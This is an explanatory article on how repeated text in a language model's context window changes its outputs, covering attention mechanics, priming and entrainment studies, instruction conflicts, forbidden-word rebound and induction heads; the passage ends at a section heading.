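# What repetition in the context window does to a language model's outputs and priorities

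## How a transformer reads its context, and what can be repeated in it

A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece. This text, called the context window, includes instructions from the company that runs the service, the user's messages, results from tools, and what the model has already written. The same passage often appears there more than once. Users repeat a request that had no effect, a search tool returns three copies of one news story, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling other programs) fills its record with the same failed command.

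Repetition of this sort changes what comes next in several ways, which have different causes. Extra copies can make a word more probable, make the model repeat itself in a loop, or raise a test score, though sometimes they make no measurable difference. None of this alters the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017, and a few facts about that design explain much of what repetition does.

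### From text to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI warns developers that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, so "French" at the start of a line and "french" in the middle of one may be different tokens. Anyone who counts how often a model repeats a word therefore has to decide which forms to count.

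For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that token *i* with logit $z_i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The effect of changing one logit is easiest to follow in odds. If a token has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When one logit goes up and the others stay fixed, the token's log-odds go up by the same amount. For example, a token with a probability of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. Adding 5 to its logit multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, which brings them to roughly 0.149. The probability is then 0.149/1.149, or about 13%. The same increase would raise a token from 50% to just over 99%. OpenAI's programming interface has had a "logit bias"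 setting that lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit, and the extremes in effect ban the token or force it.

A decoding method is the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after the software has divided all the logits by a number called the temperature. A low temperature brings sampling close to greedy decoding. The decoding method can hide or magnify the effects of repetition. If repetition raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 13%, sampling will produce it about one time in eight, but greedy decoding will never produce it while another token is more probable. A rise from 49% to 51%, however, can completely change a greedy answer.

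### How earlier text reaches the next token

Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each position in the text keeps a running vector of its own from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as

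$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector and the other terms are what each layer's two components have added. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another, so every effect that earlier text has on the next word, repetition included, must pass through attention.

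An attention layer contains many attention heads working side by side. In each head, every position has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. It puts the scores through a softmax to get weights that add up to one, and then averages the values with those weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full formula, whose core is

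$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a user has written "answer in French". When the reply begins, some head may put a large weight on the position of "French" and add information from it to the current position's residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into logits. Heads attend to different things. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it.

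*When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of transformers that work on tables of data, proves that in the idealised case of *r* identical copies of an item, the copies act like a single copy with log *r* added to its score. If one item holds 1% of the attention weight, ten copies together hold about 9%, and a hundred hold about 50%. Each further copy adds less, because the weight cannot exceed 100% and the weighted average cannot move past the value of the repeated item. This is one simple route to saturation, the point after which more copies hardly change the prediction. In a language model, each copy has a different position and different text before it, so their keys and values differ and the log *r* rule is only a rough guide.

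Sending a prompt twice to a language model can change the result, even though the proof implies that copying everything the same number of times changes nothing. The difference comes from the causal mask, which is the limit *j* ≤ *i* in the sum above. A model learns by predicting each token of its training text from the tokens before it, and if a position could draw on later tokens, its input would already contain the answer. The mask therefore blocks later tokens, in both training and use. Only the last position has access to the entire input, so researchers look there for computations that depend on the whole prompt, as in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

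Because of the causal mask, if a user asks a question and then adds "answer in French", the model processes the question without access to the instruction. If the prompt is sent twice, the second copy of the question comes after the first copy of the instruction, so the model can use the instruction while processing the question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) gives this as the reason for repeating prompts.

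The mask also makes the key-value cache possible. New text at the end cannot affect the keys and values of earlier positions, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache is temporary and normally belongs to one input, but OpenAI's guide to prompt caching describes how a later request can reuse it if the request begins with exactly the same tokens. On the company's recent models, entries have a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. The cached part stays usable if a tenth "answer in French" is added at the end of a prompt, but not if it is added at the very beginning. Reuse saves time and money, but the cache is not a memory of past conversations, because the new request has to contain the cached text.

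### What can be repeated, and how an effect shows

What a study of repetition measures varies with what it repeats. The table sorts the studies by both, with examples of a user who wants replies in French.

| Repeated text | Example | Quantity that shows an effect |
|---|---|---|
| A token | "French" ten times in a row | Logit or probability of "French" as the next token |
| A sentence | "Answer in French." ten times | Probability that the model copies the sentence again |
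| The model's own output | A reply that runs "Bien sûr. Bien sûr. Bien sûr." | Share of the output that repeats what came just before |
| A failed action | A call to a translation tool that returned an error | Probability of the identical call before and after the failure |
| A factual claim | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Share of questions on which the answer changes |
| An instruction | "Answer in French" against "Answer in English" | Share of conflicts that each instruction wins |
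| A whole prompt | The question and the instruction, twice over | Accuracy on questions with known answers |

The natural way to measure how extra text affects a token is to compare a run with the text to a run without it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the token's log-probability with the added context in front of the question and subtracts its log-probability with the question alone. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% comes to log 2, or about 0.69. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons with questions like what colour mangoes are on the inside. In one condition they put a single random word, such as "Promotion", in front of the question. Off-topic words typically began with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a mention in the context could multiply that by 10 to 100. This is a large rise in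 log-odds, roughly 2.3 to 4.6, but a word that goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 will still almost never appear in a reply.

The measured effect of repetition also depends on the readout position, the place in the text where researchers take the measurement. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to thirty times and measured its probability at two places. Directly after the repeated block, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. In a new sentence after the same block, it tended to peak early and then fall. A researcher who measured at only one place could conclude that repetition always raises a word's probability or that too much repetition lowers it, depending on the place.

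With longer strings, the same effect can look enormous or modest depending on the unit. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on tool calls that had just failed, and measured how much more probable the same call became once the failure was in the context. The log-probability of the whole call rose by 17.38 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes the exact string about 35 million times as probable. The average increase per token was about 1.03 nats, a factor of 2.8. Among four fixed candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Greedy decoding reproduced the call on none of the items before the failure and on 19% of them afterwards, which is the measure closest to what someone running an agent would notice.

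Gumaan describes the factor of 2.8 as a change in odds, which is approximately accurate only for small probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.28%, its odds also rise by a factor of about 2.8, but if it rises from 20% to 56%, its odds rise by a factor of about five.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports two measures of how models repeat their own output. The probability of another copy of a sentence rises with the number of earlier copies, then levels off. Consecutive repeats of whole sentences are also far more common in greedy output than in human writing.

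For repeated claims, researchers need a different measure because they want to know whether the model changes its answer. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question followed by many copies of one assertion, and recorded whether its answer flipped. Recording only flips can miss large shifts in probability. With two possible answers, the probability of the wrong one could rise from 2% to 45% without a flip under greedy decoding. So they also tracked where the model's internal prediction settled as the number of copies grew.

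Accuracy, the measure used when a whole prompt is repeated, has a different weakness. A second copy also makes the input longer, and length alone might affect accuracy. Leviathan and colleagues tested this by padding prompts with full stops to the same length as the doubled version. The padding did not improve performance, so the gains they found came from the repeated words.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built 1,080 scenarios in which a model receives instructions that cannot all be followed in one reply. In one, the operator's policy specifies camelCase for field names, the user asks for kebab-case, and three other sources each specify another style. A program checks which instruction each reply followed. The result is the share of replies that followed each instruction, excluding replies that followed none or gave two answers at once.

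### One request, three outcomes

Suppose a company's system message, the text it places before every conversation, tells a chatbot to answer in English. A user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "answer in French", once in one run and ten times in another. The ten copies could make the word "French" more probable in the reply, and they could make the reply more or less accurate. They could also lead the model to follow the user's instruction instead of the company's. That would violate the instruction hierarchy, the ranking developers usually intend, which puts the company's instructions above the user's.

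One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. The reply "I can't answer in French here, but the capital is Canberra" contains the repeated word and names the right city, but it doesn't follow the user's instruction. "La capitale est Sydney" does follow it, despite naming the wrong city and not containing the word "French". A study that finds a large effect on one of these measures has therefore not shown an effect on the other two.

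Even a clear rise in French replies might not be caused by the repetition itself. Ten copies make the instruction longer and may move some of its words closer to the point where the reply begins. Laddha and colleagues found that, with the wording held fixed, the order of two conflicting instructions and whether they share a message can change which one the model follows. To attribute the rise to repetition, an experimenter would have to vary only the number of copies and keep the position, the sender and the total length the same.

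## Priming: how an earlier mention changes a word's probability

In psychology, "priming" means that one experience makes a related response easier soon afterwards. In a language model, it means that a word or grammatical structure becomes more probable because it, or something related, appeared earlier in the context. In lexical priming, a word becomes more likely after it has already appeared, so a mention of "Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" later in the text. In semantic priming, the mention raises the probability of words with related meanings, such as "France". In structural priming, only the grammar carries over. After "She gave the man a book", a model is more likely to write "The chef sent the guest a cake", which has the same structure but few of the same words.

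There is strong evidence that a single mention has some influence. The evidence on further mentions is thinner, and some of it contradicts what people who write prompts often assume, that more mentions have more influence.

### One mention, even of a random word

Niu and colleagues coined the term "contextual entrainment" for the most basic form of lexical priming, in which any token already in the context gets a higher logit, whether or not it is relevant to the question. They built prompts from simple facts about 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colours. They tracked the correct answer and a wrong answer mentioned in the context, both with and without that context.

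The table gives three of their four kinds of context, with examples for the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?" The figures are averages over all the relations for one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Context | Mentioned word | Its logit | Its probability | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related: "On the inside, bananas are white." | white | 8.94 to 13.02 | 0.5% to 3% | 39% to 47% |
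| Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa | 3.05 to 7.96 | 0.008% to 0.25% | 38% to 35% |
| Random: "Promotion" | Promotion | 3.19 to 7.19 | 0.03% to 0.35% | 38% to 34% |

An earlier mention raised a word's logit in all five models tested: GPT-2 XL (2019) and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A random word gained about 4 logits in Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.4 in GPT-2 XL. Training a model to follow instructions did not remove the effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the random word rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0035% to 0.35%.

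Random words in the context usually made the correct answer slightly less likely, while related facts often made it more likely. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but switched to "Spanish" when a sentence about Russia and Russian came first. That sentence mentioned the wrong language, but it also made clear that the answer should be the name of a language.

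The fourth kind of context was a false statement, such as "On the inside, bananas are green". It raised the logit of the false word more than a true statement raised the logit of the true word. Niu and colleagues take this as a warning about misinformation, but this goes somewhat beyond what they measured. The question was about mangoes, so a higher logit for "green" does not show that the model treated the statement about bananas as true.

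Entrainment resembles induction copying, which induction heads perform, but it does not need an earlier token to recur as a trigger. The best evidence is the random word, "Promotion", which stood alone at the start of the prompt, so no earlier word could have recurred to trigger it. The related contexts are weaker evidence. In the mango example, the model's answer begins "They are", and "are" also comes directly before "white" in the context, so induction could account for part of that gain.

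### The heads that carry the effect

Niu and colleagues attached an on/off switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to find out which ones cause entrainment. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a small set of heads whose removal most widened the gap between the correct answer and the mentioned word. The resulting set contained 30 to 110 heads, or about 3% to 11% of the total, depending on the relation.

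For countries and capitals, it picked 36 heads. Without any context, the wrong capital had an average logit of 8.75 and ranked around 1,757th among possible next tokens. Mentioning it earlier raised its logit to 12.99 and its rank to about 38th. Switching off the 36 heads cancelled nearly all of this effect, leaving the logit at 8.01 and the rank around 1,290th after the same mention. The model could still recall facts without these heads, and its accuracy at learning spelling correction and translation from examples in the prompt fell by at most about three percentage points.

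The search found a different set of entrainment heads for every relation, so Niu and colleagues concluded that these heads are specific to the task. I would not rely on that conclusion.

In five runs of the search on the capitals relation alone, any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. Because the sets vary this much within one task, finding different sets for different tasks is weak evidence that the tasks use different heads.

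Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this directly across 19 kinds of relation, using prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" competes with "Beijing". A search on a mixture of all 19 relations found 80 attention heads, 75 of which also turned up in at least one single-relation search. On average, switching off all 80 heads more than restored the lead that the correct answer had lost. This worked slightly better than switching off sets tailored to each relation, and it did less damage to ordinary fact recall. A set found on one relation still worked best on that relation, so some specialisation remains. Some of the 80 heads may do induction copying, because the prompts also repeat the words before the answer.

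Entrainment also occurs with whole sentences. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* reports that, in a study of 26 models from seven families, a sentence in the prompt became a more probable reply even when it was false. This effect was weaker in larger models, but the context had more influence on replies it did not contain. Larger models therefore seem to copy the context less without being less affected by it.

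### More copies, measured in two places

Unlike these experiments, Wang's varied the number of mentions, using blocks of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 copies of a single noun. It took measurements in two places. The adjacent readout comes directly after the block, and the displaced readout comes after the opening of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Wang used the displaced readout on thirteen open models, with 182 to 258 nouns per model, and also used the adjacent readout on three of them.

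The climb at the adjacent position, which levelled off by about 20 copies, is much what the common belief would predict. The fall at the displaced position is not, and it ranged from steep to absent:

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
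| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

Wang's headline result is stronger than these averages: a reliable drop in all 13 models. For each word, the drop is

$$\frac{P_{\text{peak}} - P_{30}}{P_{\text{peak}}}$$

where the peak is the highest probability at any count from 1 to 30. But 30 copies is itself one of the candidates for the peak, so the drop can never be negative. Any unevenness in a word's curve pushes it above zero, and a positive average is almost guaranteed.

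The average curves are firmer evidence but less uniform. With the sentence opening above, 12 of 13 averages began to fall before 30 copies. With the other four openings, Qwen2.5-7B's average was still at its highest at 30 copies. In Spanish, Chinese, German and French, 30 of 42 averages began to fall early. The fall is common, but it depends on the model and the sentence that follows.

To find out which feature of the block mattered, Wang replaced the thirty copies with other material in four models. The original noun's probability was between 4% and 26% with the full block, but about 0.1% or less with no block, thirty random nouns, or thirty copies of "table". The high probability therefore comes from the exact word, not from the block's length or repetition in general. The probability is often lower with thirty copies than with three, but it is still far higher than with none.

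Those replacements do not explain the fall, because most of them remove the noun. A smaller test with 50 words comes closer to explaining it. The noun appeared once as the answer, followed by a block of words, and then the model was asked for the answer again. When the block was more copies of the noun, three of four models still showed a drop, though a much smaller one. Random nouns or copies of "table" in the same place did not produce the rise and fall, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause.

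In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the block's share of attention in the last layer grew from 0.11 at three copies to 0.47 at thirty, while each copy's share shrank. The noun's probability fell by about half over the same range, so a model can attend more to a repeated word and still become less likely to produce it. Two other models that predict the next word showed the same growth in attention. In ModernBERT-large, which fills in blanks and can read in both directions, the share barely grew. Wang measured attention on only ten words and did not alter it to test its effect, so the cause of the fall in probability is still unknown.

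These findings cover single nouns in open models of up to 14 billion parameters, with probabilities measured at one position rather than in freely written replies. A block of thirty bare nouns is also unusual in a prompt. The results refute the claim that extra copies always help, but they do not show how many copies of an instruction such as "answer in French" would work best.

### Related meanings and borrowed grammar

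One of Wang's replacement blocks also tested semantic priming, using thirty words related in meaning to the noun but not the noun itself. The noun's probability rose from 0.1% or less with no block to between 1.2% and 3.1%, a much smaller increase than the noun itself produces. The combined probability of the related words rose to between 10% and 32%, but this overstates semantic priming. The block's words came from the same list, so many of them gained probability from their own appearance in the context.

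Researchers usually test for structural priming with two versions of a sentence that mean the same thing, such as "gave the man the book" (the double-object form) and "gave the book to the man" (the prepositional form). *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) describes the standard calculation, which compares a target sentence's normalised probability after a prime of the same form with its normalised probability after a prime of the other form. The model shows structural priming if the probability is higher after the matching prime.

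That method scores sentences the experimenter has written. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, looked at what models write themselves. They gave seven open models of up to 9 billion parameters a prime sentence and then the beginning of another, such as "The student sent the", and used a trained classifier to sort the completions by form. In their strictest comparison, the two sentences shared no content words. Models produced the prepositional form in 24% to 31% of completions after a prepositional prime, against 18% to 22% after a double-object prime. They produced the rarer double-object form in 7% to 12% of completions after a double-object prime, against 4% to 5% after a prepositional one.

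Which form shows the stronger priming depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In Qwen3-8B, the prepositional form gained 11 percentage points and the double-object form gained 6, but the double-object form's rate rose to two and a half times its starting value. Low starting probabilities create the same difficulty for single words.

Word repetition and structural priming also strengthen each other. When the new sentence reused a noun from the prime, double-object completions rose from 10% to 28% in Qwen3-8B, and the rate rose in all seven models. Reusing the noun also changed the new sentence's subject, so part of the rise may be unrelated to priming. Completions that copied the prime's grammar shared more of its words than those that didn't.

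The evidence from human labelling is weaker. Pucci and colleagues labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand. Most differences pointed the expected way, but only one of six comparisons between unrelated primes and no prime was statistically reliable. The samples were small, with 100 completions per condition, and the classifier missed more than a third of the double-object sentences people identified. The effect is probably real in these models, but its size is uncertain. Each prompt contained only one prime, so the study did not test whether more primes would add to the effect.

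### Words the model has been told to avoid

An instruction such as "do not mention Paris" contains the word it forbids, so if every mention raises a word's probability, the instruction should partly defeat itself. Similarly, participants in a well-known psychological experiment who were told not to think of a white bear found it hard to avoid the thought.

A concept that a model is told to suppress still leaves a trace in the model's internal states. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared how well a concept could be recovered from those states after a plain mention, after an instruction to suppress it, and with no mention. Recovery was best after the plain mention, somewhat worse after the instruction, and far worse with no mention. If models showed the strong form of the human white bear effect, recovery would be best after the instruction, but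 the experiments did not consistently show this.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) followed "do not mention X" with up to 1,024 tokens of other text and tracked the probability of X in nine open models. They report a rebound in most of the models, meaning that X was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. The rebound was strongest when the intervening text was on the same topic and weakest when it was repetitive. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. This baseline makes the result hard to interpret, because ordinary priming that fades with distance would produce the same pattern even if the words "do not" had no effect.

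Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used a more direct comparison. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 one-word questions with and without an added line forbidding the natural answer. How often the model broke the rule depended on how probable the word had been without it. When that probability was below 0.2, the word appeared in 5% of answers. When it was 0.8 or more, the word appeared in 44%. A fitted curve gives the chance of a violation as

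$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

where $P_0$ is the word's probability before the rule. Individual questions vary widely around this curve.

Naming the word raised its probability (a rebound) in 27% of the questions where the model's most probable answer broke the rule and in 13% of those where it complied, or about one question in six overall. In most failures, then, the rule lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. For words that started at 0.8 or more, the average drop was 0.90 when the rule worked and 0.19 when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word has to stay probable to be the model's top answer.

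The effect was different for words that were unlikely to begin with. The model broke the rule on only 62 of the 1,004 questions in the lowest probability band, but on those 62 the rule had raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. On the other 942, the rule lowered the probability by 0.02, about as far as it could fall. The 62 violations fit the idea that prohibiting a word can lead the model to use it when it otherwise would not have.

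The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this comparison does not separate the two outcomes. Failures differed from successes in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the MLP components pushed harder towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it less.

Rana suggests describing what to avoid without naming it, for example "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris". This might prevent failures caused by the mention itself, but it would not help where the word was already the obvious answer, and the study did not test it. Each prompt named the word only once, so the study also did not test the popular idea that a model becomes more likely to say a word the more often someone forbids it.

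## How induction heads copy earlier text

A language model usually predicts a passage much better the second time it appears in the context. The best-understood cause is the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely, then "on", and so on to the end of the sentence.

### The circuit, step by step

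Barez and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B, where each letter is one token and the model has to predict the next. C followed B the first time, so an induction head should favour C. The obstacle is that C's key comes from C's own vector, which starts with no information about the token before it. Two heads in different layers solve this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The position of C now carries a mark that means "B came just before".
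2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the second B. This query matches keys that carry the mark for B.
3. The position of C has that mark, so most of the attention weight goes there.
4. The value at that position carries the identity of C. The head adds it to the residual stream at the end of the text, which raises C's logit.

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The position with the matching mark gets an attention score of 4, and all others get 0.

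| Position | Token | Mark (the token before it) | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | C | B | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | B | A | 0 | 0.017 |

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the rest of the model gives them logits of 1, 1, 0 and 3. Without the induction head, C has a probability of 4% and D has 76%. Now suppose the head adds five times each position's attention weight to the logit of the token at that position. C gains about 4.7, while A and B gain about 0.2 each. C's probability rises to 80%, and D's falls to 15%.

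Extra copies add little if they all agree. When "A B C" comes twice before the final "A B", two positions match, but their combined weight rises only from 0.93 to 0.95. An extra copy matters more when the copies conflict. After "A B C A B D A B", C and D each get a weight of 0.47. With one more "A B C" at the start, C gets 0.64 and D gets 0.32.

Real heads only approximate this rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it in two-layer models, in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Scherlis replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions remained. The previous-token head kept 99%. The induction head kept about 65% with exact matching on one token. Adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter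 of the head's contribution outside the simple rule.

### How researchers identify the heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Grammar and facts don't help predict random tokens, so a model can only do well by using the earlier copy. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

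The prefix-matching score, often called the induction score, is an average attention weight. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. It feeds the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and computes for each head

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=T}^{2T-2} a_{i,\,i-T+1}$$

Here *T* is 50, positions count from zero, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. Position *i* − *T* + 1 comes just after the earlier copy of the current token. A head that always puts all its weight there scores 1. The procedure accepts every head scoring above 0.3, rejects every head scoring below 0.1, and sets the cut-off between those values at a bend in the ranked scores.

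Induction heads are easy to find by this kind of measure. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 by chance.

Olsson and colleagues calculate a head's copying score from how much its output changes each logit. They subtract the average change, set negative values to zero, and calculate what share of the remaining increase goes to the token the head attends to. They then rescale this share to run from −1 to 1.

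Some later studies use only the prefix-matching score. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, argue that nearly all heads copy to some degree, so the copying score separates induction heads less cleanly. But a head can attend to the right position and then write something other than the exact token, which the prefix-matching score doesn't detect. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, a probe that measured only prefix matching was worse at finding the examples that build the mechanism than one that included the head's output.

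### A sudden appearance in training

Elhage and colleagues discovered the circuit in 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. A year later, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to test whether the same heads explained in-context learning, a much broader ability.

They called this ability in-context learning and measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The measure is the difference in loss between the two, where loss is the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, 1% to 2% of the way through training for a large model. A difference of 0.4 nats means the later token gets, on average, about 1.5 times the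 probability. The difference then stayed nearly constant until the end of training and was similar across model sizes.

Induction heads appeared in the same short period. The changes in individual predictions also fit the copying rule, including its mistakes. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a name that recurs. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

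Coincidence in time could have another explanation, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A transformer with one layer cannot form the two-step circuit, and normally it shows little in-context learning. They gave each head keys that mix the current position with the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns a value of σ between 0 and 1 for each head. These keys supply the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. With them, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

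The strongest evidence comes from ablation, switching off part of a model to see what changes. In small models without MLPs, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence only suggestive that the heads were the main cause. They did not run the test on their large models, which would have taken much more compute.

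In these ablations, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept all later attention patterns as they were. Previous-token heads work by changing later attention patterns, so the method hides their importance and mainly measures the final copying step. Switching off most other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from context or by ordinary means, so damaging the ordinary means leaves more for the context to contribute. Higher measured in-context learning therefore does not always mean a better model.

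### Other heads do more of few-shot learning

"In-context learning" more commonly means the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the main mechanism for in-context learning in general. Others took this to include few-shot learning, but later work points to different heads for that ability.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes the task, such as giving a word's opposite. To score a head on that task, researchers average its output over many prompts that list words with their opposites, then insert the average into a prompt whose answers they have shuffled. The head gets a high function-vector score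 if this makes the model more likely to give the correct opposite.

In the first test, switching off induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But function-vector heads also have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so the two groups were hard to separate. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads still reduced accuracy severely when the top induction heads were left intact.

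In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads did have more effect than function-vector heads on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. The difference shrank as models grew. The original finding therefore holds up reasonably well for that measure, but it does not extend to learning tasks from examples.

The two kinds of head may still be related. In the Pythia models, an open family with saved snapshots from training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

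*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found a similar division of labour in less usual designs.

The 2026 study covered models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers several times. In both, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens, while function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks.

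Induction heads have a clearer role when order matters. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studied models' bias towards whatever came directly after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating heads with high induction scores reduced this bias substantially, but ablating random heads did not. Ablating the high-scoring heads also impaired the models' ability to recall a list in order more than ablating random heads did.

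MLPs also contribute to this copying. *Reading Without a Reader* tested how well a model completes a copied sequence after removing either the top induction head or the MLP in the same layer. Removing the MLP hurt performance about as much as removing the head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the MLP lowered the study's score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

### Copying meaning instead of exact tokens

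Some induction heads also continue text that resembles an earlier passage without matching it word for word. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When the context held the same text in English, French and German, the translation head attended to the earlier word with the same meaning as the next word. The position it attended to jumped back and forth because word order differs between the languages. Its output favoured the correct translation overall, but not at every word, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation. The same head also copied random tokens exactly.

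They tested the pattern-matching head on lines that paired words from fixed categories, such as a month and an animal, followed by a number for the type of line. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird". On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct places.

These examples are hand-picked, so they show that such heads exist but not how common they are. If such heads are common, a paraphrase could have some of the same effect as an exact copy. Barez and colleagues describe later work that breaks the activity of attention layers into simpler features. In that work, induction looks more like a computation spread over many features in several layers than something done by a few isolated heads.

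### Repetition neurons

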